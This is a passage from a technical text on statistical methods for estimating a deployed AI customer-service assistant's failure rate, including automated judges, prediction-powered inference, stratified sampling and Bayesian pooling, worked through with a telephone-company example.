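|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers: failure** | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| **Reviewers: no failure** | 5 | 133 | 138 |
| **Total** | 14 | 136 | 150 |

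The judge also scored 3,000 other conversations and flagged 10% of them. On the labelled set it flagged 9.3%, while the reviewers found failures in 8.0%, so its measured bias is 1.3 percentage points. The original method therefore estimates a failure rate of 10.0 − 1.3 = 8.7%.

For PPI++, the covariance between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled set is 9/150 − (12/150)(14/150) = 0.0525, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.0846. The best weight is 0.0525/(1.05 × 0.0846), or about 0.59. The judge's flag rate was 0.67 percentage points higher on the unlabelled conversations than on the labelled ones, so the estimate is 8.0 + 0.59 × 0.67, or about 8.4%.

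| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 8.0% | 2.2 points | 150 |
| Original method (weight 1) | 8.7% | 2.0 points | about 190 |
| PPI++ (weight 0.59) | 8.4% | 1.7 points | about 260 |

The judge's verdicts are thus worth about 110 extra labels, or 11 hours of reviewing. Running the judge on more conversations would add little, because its correlation with the reviewers is 0.67. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would make the 150 labels only as informative as about 270.

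The company should be wary of turning this standard error into a confidence bound. The normal approximation gives a 95% upper bound of 11.2% for PPI++. With the reviewers' labels alone, it gives 11.6%, while the exact Clopper-Pearson method gives 12.6%. So most of the apparent improvement from 12.6% to 11.2% comes from replacing the exact method with the normal approximation. That approximation is poor with only 12 failures, and the estimated covariance depends on the 9 failures that the judge and the reviewers both found.

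If the labelled set contains no serious failures, PPI++ fails in the same way as the normal approximation without a judge. It gives the judge's verdicts zero weight, so the estimated serious-failure rate is 0% with a standard error of 0, regardless of what the judge found in the other 3,000 conversations. Yet 22% of samples of 150 conversations would contain no serious failures even if the assistant's true serious-failure rate were 1%.

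The judge also saves fewer labels when failures are rare. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for the squared correlation in terms of the failure rate and the judge's two error rates. In the example, the judge catches 75% of failures and wrongly flags 3.6% of good conversations. If those rates stayed the same, the savings would be as follows:

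| True failure rate | Share of labels the judge could save |
|---|---|
| 20% | 55% |
| 8% | 44% |
| 2.5% | 24% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

At a failure rate of 1%, the judge raises almost five false alarms for every real failure it flags. A judge that saves a lot of work when the company measures all failures may therefore save very little when the company tests the claim that the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%.

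### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen cases, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), however many cases it scores.

They then prove that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the reviewers at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

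Suppose the assistant in the example fails in 12 of 150 conversations and the judge also makes 12 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 12 failures and its mistakes are all false alarms. Half of its flags are wrong, *ρ*² is 0.46, and the 150 human labels combined with the judge give at most the precision of 276 human labels alone. If some of the mistakes were missed failures instead, the judge would be even less useful.

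The factor-of-two limit assumes that the judge is no more accurate than the model. It doesn't strictly apply to the original example, where the judge made 8 mistakes and the assistant failed 12 times. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues give a limit of 2/*ε*, where *ε* is the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the model's. Here the limit is a factor of 3, and the actual gain was 1.7.

By the same formula, a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by 90%, a factor of 10, only if it makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the assistant. If the assistant fails in 2.5% of conversations, the judge can be wrong in at most 0.5%. The company would struggle to confirm that the judge is this accurate, because its own reviewers probably disagree with one another more often than that.

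In experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues had the judge grade answers against its own instead of the answer key. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts compared chatbots' replies, the possible gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used. In a 2018 study that Dorner and colleagues cite, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang used essentially the same method with the automatic text metrics of the time and improved data efficiency by only about 10%.

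The limit does not apply if the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. A telephone company that runs a small, cheap model for its customers may be able to use a leading model as such a judge. Finding one is harder for a company that already gives its customers the best model available.

Reference answers and tools can also help by making judging much easier than answering. If the judge can see how staff eventually settled a dispute, or can look up the correct amount in the billing system, it may catch nearly every wrong figure, though not every misleading statement. The company can test whether reference answers help by measuring the correlation on its labelled conversations with and without those answers.

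A judge can also report a probability of failure instead of a yes or no. In the MMLU experiments this always increased the gain, but a factor of two remained the limit for PPI++ when the judge was less accurate than the model. (The proof uses a version of accuracy adapted to probabilities.)

### What an agreement rate leaves out

A high rate of agreement with people, which suppliers of automated judges often advertise, does not rule out a large bias in the estimated failure rate. Suppose the assistant fails in 5% of conversations and the judge agrees with the reviewers 95% of the time. The judge might miss every failure, giving an estimate of 0%, or it might catch every failure and raise an equal number of false alarms, giving an estimate of 10%. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, the bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction when the agreement rate is *r*.

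An unbiased judge with high agreement can also be useless, because chance agreement is high when failures are rare. A judge that flagged a random 5% of these conversations would agree with the reviewers 90.5% of the time, but its correlation with them would be zero, so it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

The bias can also differ between models, which distorts rankings. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this by using GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the answer key for MMLU. They then created imaginary models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes. The more mistakes they corrected, the lower the imaginary model scored, because it shared fewer of GPT-4's errors. Similarly, an automated judge that misinterprets a late-fee policy would mark down a billing assistant that explains the policy correctly.

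For this reason, the company should measure the judge's bias again whenever it compares assistants. Gao and colleagues recommend running both systems on the same inputs and correcting the difference between their scores. In their translation data, this almost always gave a more precise estimate of the difference than using separate inputs.

### Too few labels to tune the weight

"PPI++: Efficient Prediction-Powered Inference" says that the method's confidence intervals "always improve on classical intervals" computed from human labels alone. Mani and colleagues show that this is true only when there are many labels. PPI++ uses the labels to estimate how much weight to give the automated judgements. When there are few labels, the error in that estimate can reduce precision by more than the judgements increase it.

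If *H* and *J* follow a bell curve (the Gaussian case), the condition is simple. PPI++ beats labels alone only if

$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

With 20 human labels, adding the automated judgements improves the estimate only if their correlation with the human labels exceeds 0.24. With 150 labels, the correlation must exceed 0.08. The judge in the worked example has a correlation of 0.67, well above both thresholds. A judge no better than chance would make the estimate slightly worse at any sample size.

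Intervals that are too narrow are a more serious problem. The usual formula for the standard error treats the weight as if the company had known it in advance. The estimated variance then equals the labels-only variance minus a quantity that can't be negative, so the PPI++ interval is never wider than the one from human labels alone, even when the PPI++ estimate is less precise.

Calculating the weight from the same labels it is applied to generally introduces a small bias, which *cross-fitting* avoids. The company splits the labelled conversations into two halves, calculates the weight from one half and applies it to the other, then swaps them and averages the two estimates. But each weight is then calculated from half as many labels, so the Gaussian threshold rises to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.12 with 150.

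Mani and colleagues tested both versions on data from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. They drew many small labelled samples from a large data set in which the correlation between predictions and true labels was 0.81. The ordinary version of PPI++ needed about 10 labels to reduce the error, and the cross-fitted version needed about 20. The Gaussian formulas give 4 and 8, so they seem to underestimate how many labels are needed for data of this kind. With 20 labels, intervals from the ordinary version contained the true value only 87% of the time, while cross-fitted intervals did better.

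These results concern samples of fewer than 50 labels, so they don't rule out PPI++ for a company with 150. However, when failures are rare, the number of failures matters as much as the number of labels. A set of 150 conversations with two serious failures contains very little information about how well the judge detects them. Mani and colleagues derive an exact formula for the variance of cross-fitted PPI++, which holds for any kind of data. A company can use the formula to decide in advance whether PPI++ is worthwhile if it is willing to guess how often the judge flags conversations, and how often the judge is right when it does and doesn't flag them.

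Tests that don't assume a bell curve only partly solve the problem. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the usual test for comparing two systems with PPI++ produced too many false positives when there were few labels. A *permutation test*, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, was more reliable. But it assumes the data are symmetric around their average. That may be reasonable for the difference between two similar assistants, but not for one assistant's failures, where most conversations score 0 and a few score 1.

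### Choosing which conversations to label

The company can also use the judge's scores to prevent an unlucky draw, rather than correct for one afterwards. In *stratified sampling*, it sorts the conversations into groups by the judge's score and labels the same share of each group. In the worked example, the judge flagged 10% of the unlabelled conversations, so the company would label 15 flagged conversations and 135 others. It would then average the reviewers' verdicts, without using the judge's scores in the estimate.

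Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how many human labels each approach saves in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took collections in which people had already judged every answer, hid those judgements, and revealed a quarter of them at a time. Three of the collections record which of two answers people preferred. In the fourth, AttributedQA, people had judged whether the sources cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between an estimate and the result with every judgement revealed.

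On the preference data, sorting answers into ten groups by score reduced the error by 7% to 38%. Correcting the estimate with the scores, without sorting, reduced it by 5% to 38%. But after sorting, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% in the main comparisons. Both methods use the same information, so a company that has already sorted its conversations by score has little reason to also correct the estimate with PPI++.

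The company can also label a larger share of the groups in which the reviewers' verdicts vary most. In the worked example, 64% of the flagged conversations were real failures, compared with about 2% of the others, so the outcome is much less certain in the flagged group. The best split of 150 labels would be about 40 flagged conversations and 110 others. The company would then weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of all conversations. This would reduce the standard error from 1.7 to about 1.5 points if the 64% and 2% figures were correct.

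Relying on the judge's confidence is risky because its confident judgements may be wrong. For one AttributedQA system, the judge scored every answer in the top-scoring group as almost certainly well supported, so the rule that Liu and colleagues tested gave that group 5 human labels instead of 25. But people had accepted only 77% of those answers, and the error rose by 71.7%. For another system, the same rule cut the error by 49.5%. Overall, the rule helped for 13 of the 19 systems.

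Labelling mainly flagged conversations is also a poor way to test the 2.5% claim. Suppose reviewers check every flagged conversation but only 50 of the others, and find no serious failures among the 50. By the zero-failure rule, the serious-failure rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 5.8%. Since most conversations are unflagged, the company has to label many of them, no matter how good it thinks the judge is.

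*Active* methods go further and choose individual cases. The version by Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, assigns each case its own probability *π* of receiving a human label. When a reviewer does label a case, the estimate counts the judge's error on it 1/*π* times, which makes up for similar cases that nobody labelled:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average of}\;\; J + \frac{H-J}{\pi}\;[\text{if labelled}]$$

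The best probability of sending a case to a reviewer is proportional to the size of the judge's typical error on that kind of case, up to a maximum of 1. An active method would therefore send a reviewer more of the disputes about cancelled contracts if the judge often misreads them. But the company must know in advance where the judge errs, and it needs labels to find that out.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive how many cases to label when the choice is random and the judge's weight is 1. Let *c* be the price of one automated verdict divided by the price of one human label. The best share to label is

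$$\sqrt{c \times \frac{\text{average squared error of the judge}}{\mathrm{Var}(H) - \text{average squared error of the judge}}}$$

In the worked example, the judge's average squared error is 8/150, or 0.053, and the variance of the reviewers' verdicts is 0.074. If a human label costs 100 times as much as an automated verdict, the company should label about 16% of the conversations it runs through the judge. It labelled 150 of 3,150, or about 5%, which would be the best share only if a human label cost more than 1,000 times as much as an automated verdict. So the company would probably have done better with fewer automated verdicts and more human labels.

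Active methods did less well against stratified sampling than against random sampling. Liu and colleagues tested a method that uses an initial round of labels to find where the judge errs. On AttributedQA, it beat a random choice of cases within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat simple stratified sampling with ten score groups for only 4. Another rule used an initial round of labels to decide how many labels each group should get. Its best version reduced the error for 17 of 19 systems compared with dividing the labels using the judge's scores. But its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time, because the first labels influenced their own weight. The same version helped in only one of eight comparisons on preference data.

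Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with stratified sampling in proportion to group size and a weighted average of the human labels. This also suits the telephone company, because it is easy to explain to a supplier or an auditor and requires no estimated weight. However, as with repeated runs of a fixed suite, the published savings apply to estimating the average for a fixed collection, not the failure rate for future disputes.

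If several judges are available, the company can combine them. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for dividing a budget between human labels and judges of different price and quality. For example, a cheap judge might score every conversation, a more expensive one might score a few hundred to correct the cheap judge's average, and reviewers might label a few dozen to correct the expensive judge. In three kinds of language-model evaluation, the method had lower error than existing ones for the same budget. It relied mainly on cheap judges when the budget was small and brought in better ones as the budget grew. To find the best division, the company has to know how the judges' scores correlate with one another and with the reviewers' labels, and estimating these correlations again requires an initial set of labelled cases.

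### Correcting for known error rates

An older method starts from the judge's two error rates. It solves the equation that gave the recorded failure rate when reviewers made mistakes, but now for a judge. If the judge catches a share *s* of failures (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags a share *a* of good conversations, then

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - a}{s - a}$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 for medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language-model judges. In the worked example, *s* is 9/12 and *a* is 5/138, so the estimate from the 3,000 unlabelled conversations is (0.10 − 0.036)/(0.75 − 0.036), or 8.9%.

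If a developer published a judge together with its sensitivity and false-alarm rate, a deployer could estimate its own failure rate without labelling anything, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the deployer's conversations as in the developer's tests. Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of conversations and the judge's false-alarm rate is 6% at this company instead of the published 3.6%. The judge would flag about 7.4% of conversations, and the formula would give a failure rate of 5.3%.

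When failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimated failure rate much more than an equal error in the sensitivity. Shen and colleagues show that the ratio of the two effects is the ratio of good conversations to failures. At a failure rate of 2.5%, the false-alarm error therefore has 39 times the effect.

With few labels, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines language models that recommend items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three of the labelled items were actually missing, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

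The error rates are estimates, so the interval has to include their uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a labelled set, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate an interval for its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, the study repeatedly redrew both the papers and the two accuracy figures at random. The calculation still relies on the assumption that the judge's accuracy was the same for all the pairs.

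Including this uncertainty can make an estimate too imprecise to be of much use. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions. Correcting for the scorer's error rates reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The corrected figure was closer to the 7.0 points found by a more careful rater (itself a language model), but even the direction of the difference was uncertain.

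Shen and colleagues combine the two approaches by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labelled cases. On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce. Achieving a 30% reduction by labelling alone would take about 43% more labels. However, the method introduces a small bias if the range is wrong, and the theory does not yet cover its use of the same labels twice. It is therefore better suited to tracking an assistant's failure rate during development than to supporting a formal reliability claim.

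### Labels from the same deployment

Prediction-powered inference can do without published error rates because the company measures the judge's bias itself. But the labelled and unlabelled conversations must then come from the same deployment, with the same customers and the same service configuration. If the labelled cases come from elsewhere, the original method has an expected value of

$$\text{true failure rate} + (\text{judge's bias in the deployment} - \text{judge's bias on the labelled cases})$$

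Suppose the judge overstates the failure rate by 1 point on a public test suite and by 4 points on the company's own conversations, because real customers write less clearly. If the human labels come from the public suite, the estimate will be 3 points too high on average. PPI++ doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller weight only moves the estimate closer to the failure rate on the public suite.

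*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* describes a case like this. The study had a separate set of 288 audited answers but did not use them to correct its scores through prediction-powered inference, because there was no evidence that the scorer made the same errors on those answers as on the target cases.

The telephone company can meet the condition by drawing 3,150 conversations at random from one period and then choosing 150 of those at random for the reviewers. If it uses stratified sampling, it chooses at random within each group. It shouldn't let reviewers skip long or confusing transcripts, or replace them with conversations that customers complained about, because the judge's errors on either kind may be unusual. Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they label a conversation, because seeing it tends to pull their labels towards the judge's and makes the judge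 look more accurate than it is. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict.

A developer could supply a good judge, instructions for using it and software for the calculations. It couldn't supply the 150 labels unless it had access to the company's conversations and knew what the company counts as a failure.

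## Using results from other tasks and other deployments

The developer can't label the telephone company's conversations, but unlike the company, it has results on thousands of other tasks, and perhaps from other deployments of the same model. These results are useful only if the model fails in the new deployment for much the same reasons as it did in the earlier tasks and deployments. Without this similarity, some methods give wrong estimates, while others give estimates that are only less precise.

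### Reweighting published results

Suppose the company has no labels. The developer has published the result for every item in a customer-support suite, along with the kind of dispute. The company knows its own mix from past calls, which it can sort by kind without judging any of the assistant's answers. It gives each item a weight *w*, the share of that kind among its own disputes divided by the share in the suite. With *H* equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

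$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i H_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is the weighting from importance sampling, applied to tests that someone else has already run. Suppose the suite has 600 duplicate charges, 350 late fees and 50 cancelled contracts, and the model failed on 6, 7 and 10 of them. Its unweighted failure rate is 2.3%. At company B from the earlier example, 15% of disputes concern cancelled contracts, three times their share of the suite, so each of those 50 items counts three times and the estimate rises to 4.1%. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, about what company B would get by labelling 480 of its own disputes. The 50 cancelled contracts account for almost 90% of the estimate's variance.

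*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory of such reweighted scores. The theory assumes that the weights are known. Like the covariance formula for benchmarks, it also assumes that the suite includes every kind of dispute the deployment receives and that the model is as reliable on each kind in the deployment as in the suite. Equal reliability is the riskier of these last two assumptions. If company B's documents omit a recent policy change and the assistant fails on 40% of the company's cancelled contracts, the true failure rate is 7.1%, but reweighting would still give 4.1%, with the same small standard error.

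Zhang and colleagues tested a way to estimate success by difficulty, school grade or question length from a few labels and many automated scores. On eight benchmarks, with 50 to 200 labels for 500 items, its mean squared error was on average 5.5 times lower than that of estimates from the labels alone. A developer could therefore produce a detailed breakdown from fairly few labels. Zhang and colleagues did not test reweighting in experiments.

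Whether it would publish one is less certain. Burnell and colleagues, who found item-level results to be rare, think many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish before they do. They mention an exception, the HELM benchmark for language models, whose creators released results for every item.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Two disputes about late fees can differ a lot in difficulty. A predictor, also called an assessor, estimates the chance of success on each case from that case's features.

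*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes every task by the same 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and understanding what other people think. A language model scores the task on each demand, from 0 to 5 or more, using a written rubric. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding what other people think and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

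Zhou and colleagues scored 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models on them. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 numbers. They measured each predictor's *AUROC*, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also measured its *calibration error*, which is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates among cases with similar predictions.

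| Cases used to test the predictor | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the demand scores on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on tasks left out of training, so the demand scores seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and by only 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the training data, which lacked many combinations of demands and had few very hard items. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now old. These figures come from the 2025 version of the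 paper, and *Nature* has since published a later version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

The telephone company could score the demands of its past disputes and average the predicted chances of failure. The AUROC is the wrong measure for judging this estimate, because halving every predicted chance of failure would halve the estimated failure rate without changing the AUROC. Calibration matters more, and a calibration error of 4 percentage points is larger than the company's limit of 2.5%. If the predicted failure rate were 2%, the true rate could easily be 5%.

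The company also has reason to expect worse-than-average calibration. The predictor was trained to predict whether answers match benchmark answer keys, not whether they meet the company's requirements. Few of the tasks were interactive, and only about 300 items required understanding other people's minds, as a conversation with an annoyed customer does.

Ranking cases is a more realistic use, because the company could test the disputes with the highest predicted risk first or send them to staff. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for predictors that forecast whether a model will succeed on a case before the model sees it. It supplies item-level results for testing forecasts on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and it assesses each model together with a predictor. A deployer might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate model if the deployer could predict where that model would fail.

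### Adding a few local labels

With even 30 labelled conversations, the company can combine its own results with the developer's. In *partial pooling*, the estimate for one deployment moves part of the way towards the average of the others, and moves further when local data are scarce. If the developer's figure is *p*₀ and counts as *n*₀ cases, and the company finds *k* failures in *n* conversations, then

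$$\text{pooled estimate} = \frac{n_0\,p_0 + k}{n_0 + n}$$

A company can combine the developer's results with its own using the Bayesian method from the section on sample sizes, with a more favourable prior. Suppose the developer reports from experience that the model fails in 3% of support conversations, and the company gives this rate the weight of 100 conversations. The company then finds 3 failures in 30 of its own conversations. The pooled estimate is (3 + 3)/(100 + 30), or 4.6%, compared with 10% from the company's data alone.

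If the company's disputes resemble those of other deployers, most of its excess failures were bad luck. The pooled estimate is then closer to the true failure rate than the local estimate is, and using it keeps the company from rejecting a decent assistant. But if the company's true failure rate is 10%, the pooled estimate is less than half of that, and even its 95% upper limit of 8.0% is too low. The interval from the local data alone extends to 24%, so it isn't much help for planning, but it does include the true rate.

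Pooling can also overestimate a failure rate. A company with unusually easy disputes might see no failures in 30 conversations and still get an estimate of 2.3%. If the prior correctly describes the whole population of deployments, pooling reduces the average error, but the remaining errors fall mainly on unusual deployments. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise estimates that are accurate on average while its least typical customers kept getting bad ones. Labeling more of a customer's own conversations corrects this only slowly. If the true failure rate were 10%, the pooled estimate would typically be 6.5% after 100 local conversations and 8.8% after 500.

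A lot therefore depends on the 100. It should reflect how much failure rates vary between deployments, and not how many cases the developer has tested. A prior with mean *p*₀ and strength *n*₀ implies a spread of

$$\text{standard deviation between deployments} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0+1}}$$

A prior with a mean of 3% and the weight of 100 cases implies that true failure rates vary across deployments with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Only about one deployment in 470 would have a failure rate above 10%. If the true rates at the developer's existing customers had a standard deviation of 4 points, the same formula would give the prior the weight of only 17 cases, and the company's estimate of its own failure rate would be 7.5%.

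A developer that had tested 10,000 conversations from a single customer would know that customer's failure rate very well, but not how much failure rates vary between customers. If it still gave its 3% figure the weight of 1,000 cases, the company's three failures would barely change the estimate, which would be 3.2%. Before accepting such a figure, the company should ask for each deployment's failure rate and the number of cases behind it.

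### A range of priors and a range of profiles

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* proposes a model, HIP-LLM, that estimates the strength of pooling from the data and allows for doubt about the prior. It divides a language model's uses into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Within a domain, it assumes

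$$\theta_j \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu\big), \qquad \mu \sim \text{Beta}(a,b), \qquad \nu \sim \text{Gamma}(c,d)$$

Here *θ*ⱼ is the success rate in subdomain *j*, *μ* is the domain's typical success rate, and *ν* is the strength of pooling, which was 100 in the example above. If the subdomains turn out to have similar success rates, the estimate of *ν* rises, and the estimate for a subdomain with few labels moves closer to the rest. HIP-LLM treats separate domains as independent, so good results in coding don't raise the estimate for legal work. It then weights the subdomains and domains by the operational profile.

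Someone still has to choose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. HIP-LLM accepts a range for each, repeats the calculation for many combinations, and reports the highest and lowest results. In the simpler example, suppose the company thinks the typical failure rate is between 2% and 5% and gives that rate the weight of 30 to 100 cases. Its pooled estimate is then between 3.8% and 7.5%, and a cautious company would plan for 7.5%.

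Setting a separate range for each parameter can allow reliability values that the assessor meant to exclude. One worked example in the paper represents a belief that reliability is between 80% and 90% by letting *a* run from 8 to 18 and *b* from 2 to 4. These ranges also allow *a* = 8 with *b* = 4, which gives a mean reliability of 67%.

The operational profile can be uncertain too, and HIP-LLM can represent it as a distribution instead of fixed shares. If the telephone company doesn't know whether its mix will look like company A's or company B's, its failure rate could be from 2.2% to 4.1%, even if it knows the rate for each kind of dispute exactly. The company could narrow that range by keeping better records of what customers call about, but not by labelling more conversations of each kind.

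Uncertainty about the profile matters less for a model that performs about equally well across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two reading tests where GPT-4o's scores were far apart. Its combined success rate changes by only about 5 percentage points when the mix shifts from nine tenths one test to nine tenths the other. A developer that doesn't know its customers' mix of tasks can therefore promise more about the reliability of a model like this.

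The evidence for HIP-LLM itself is thin. In a simulation with 1,900 cases and a true success rate of 58.6%, its 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0% when given the correct profile. A plain Bayesian estimate with no shared information gave 54.9% to 60.6%. Both intervals contain the true rate, but one comparison can't establish how often either method's intervals would do so. The experiments with real models used only two subdomains per domain, which is too few to learn much about how similar subdomains are. They also based the profile on the sizes of the benchmarks. HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent, which suits separate chats better than long jobs where an early error affects later steps.

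### Sharing what a judge's scores mean

Prediction-powered inference, which corrects an automated judge's average with local human labels, can also draw on labels from elsewhere. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use other tasks to learn how a judge's scores translate into human judgements. The simpler of their two methods has four steps:

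1. Collect the labelled cases from every task except the new one.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the human label from the judge's score. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down.
3. Replace each of the judge's scores on the new task with the value from the curve.
4. Estimate the new task's average by prediction-powered inference, with that task's own human labels.

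The labels from other tasks affect only the first three steps, which in effect build a new judge before anyone uses the local labels. Since prediction-powered inference with a fixed weight corrects any judge's bias, a curve that is wrong for the telephone company widens the company's interval but doesn't bias its estimate. With partial pooling, other deployments' failure rates enter the estimate itself and can bias it.

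Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, with many labels, the new method can improve on PPI++, the version with an adjustable weight, only if the curve is not a straight line. A straight line turns a score *J* into *aJ* + *b*. The constant *b* cancels when the method subtracts one average score from another, and PPI++ can undo the factor *a* by changing its weight. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels stays the same, and so does the smallest possible variance.

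For example, suppose a judge rates each conversation's risk as 0, 1 or 2, and these invented figures apply:

| Judge's score | Share of conversations | Failures according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2% |
| 1 | 15% | 4% |
| 2 | 5% | 70% |

The steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are equal in the raw scores, although nearly all the extra risk is in the second step. The judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 25% with the raw scores, and by 41% if they were replaced with the percentages in the last column. A judge that answers only yes or no can't benefit from such a replacement, because two points always lie on a straight line. A developer that wants its customers to learn from one another's labels should therefore supply a judge that gives graded scores.

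In their case study, Emmenegger and colleagues examined whether models answer questions about the 2024 US presidential election differently when users mention their race or party. They used answers by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 186 questions. Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers to two versions of the prompt, such as the plain question and the same question after "I am a Democrat". For each task, they wanted to estimate how similar in meaning the paired answers were on average. People rated 40 of the pairs, usually with five ratings per pair, and GPT-5 mini scored all 186. The study needed 5,760 participants.

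The shared curve gave narrower confidence intervals than either ordinary prediction-powered inference or a curve fitted to each task's own labels. Nobody rated all 186 pairs for any task, so it is unknown whether the intervals had their stated coverage. Emmenegger and colleagues could check coverage only in a version of the study that used GPT-5 mini's scores in place of human ratings and GPT-4o mini as the judge. In that version, intervals based on few labels contained the true value too rarely when the method tuned its weight. Fixing the weight at 1 improved coverage, so they fixed it at 1 for the human ratings too.

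They also simulated tasks with very different curves. The shared curve then fitted no single task well and gave less precise estimates. Their second method, which blends the shared curve with one learned locally, did better on these tasks, but it needs more local labels to become stable.

The telephone company would benefit from a curve that a developer could share without sharing other customers' conversations. But similarity ratings vary from pair to pair, and serious failures are rare enough that a sample of 40 conversations may well contain none. A curve from elsewhere can't make up for that. The method therefore suits common problems, such as poor tone, better than the company's acceptance test.

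### Other models' scores on the same cases

If the company has already run several older assistants on its test suite, it can use their scores to evaluate a new one with fewer runs. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) arranges scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. The new model's row is mostly empty. *Matrix completion*, a technique behind many film recommendations, fills the gaps using patterns in the other rows. For example, the new model may resemble one older model on arithmetic and another on writing. Prediction-powered inference then corrects the filled-in scores using the prompts on which the new model was actually scored.

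On five text benchmarks, with roughly 10% to 20% of prompts scored, this method narrowed confidence intervals by more than 20% on average, and by more than 30% on one benchmark. Narrowing them by 20% without the method would take about 56% more scored prompts. Coverage stayed close to the stated 90%. When Fisch and colleagues skipped the correction and treated the filled-in scores as real, the intervals no longer had valid coverage.

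This method also lets the company run the new model on only some of the prompts, whereas an automated judge needs the model's answer to every prompt it scores. That makes the method attractive for comparing a developer's update with the old version. It doesn't help a company with no test suite, because the older models must have answered the same prompts. The new model still has to answer some of them, and somebody has to score those answers.

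### Testing whether the new use resembles the old ones

All of these methods assume to some degree that the new use resembles the old ones in the ways that cause failures. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the general demand scales assume that all cognitive tasks share common ground, which a moderate number of basic capabilities may cover. That is plausible for reading a bill or adding up charges, but it doesn't account for an assistant that fails because the company's document store contains last year's prices.

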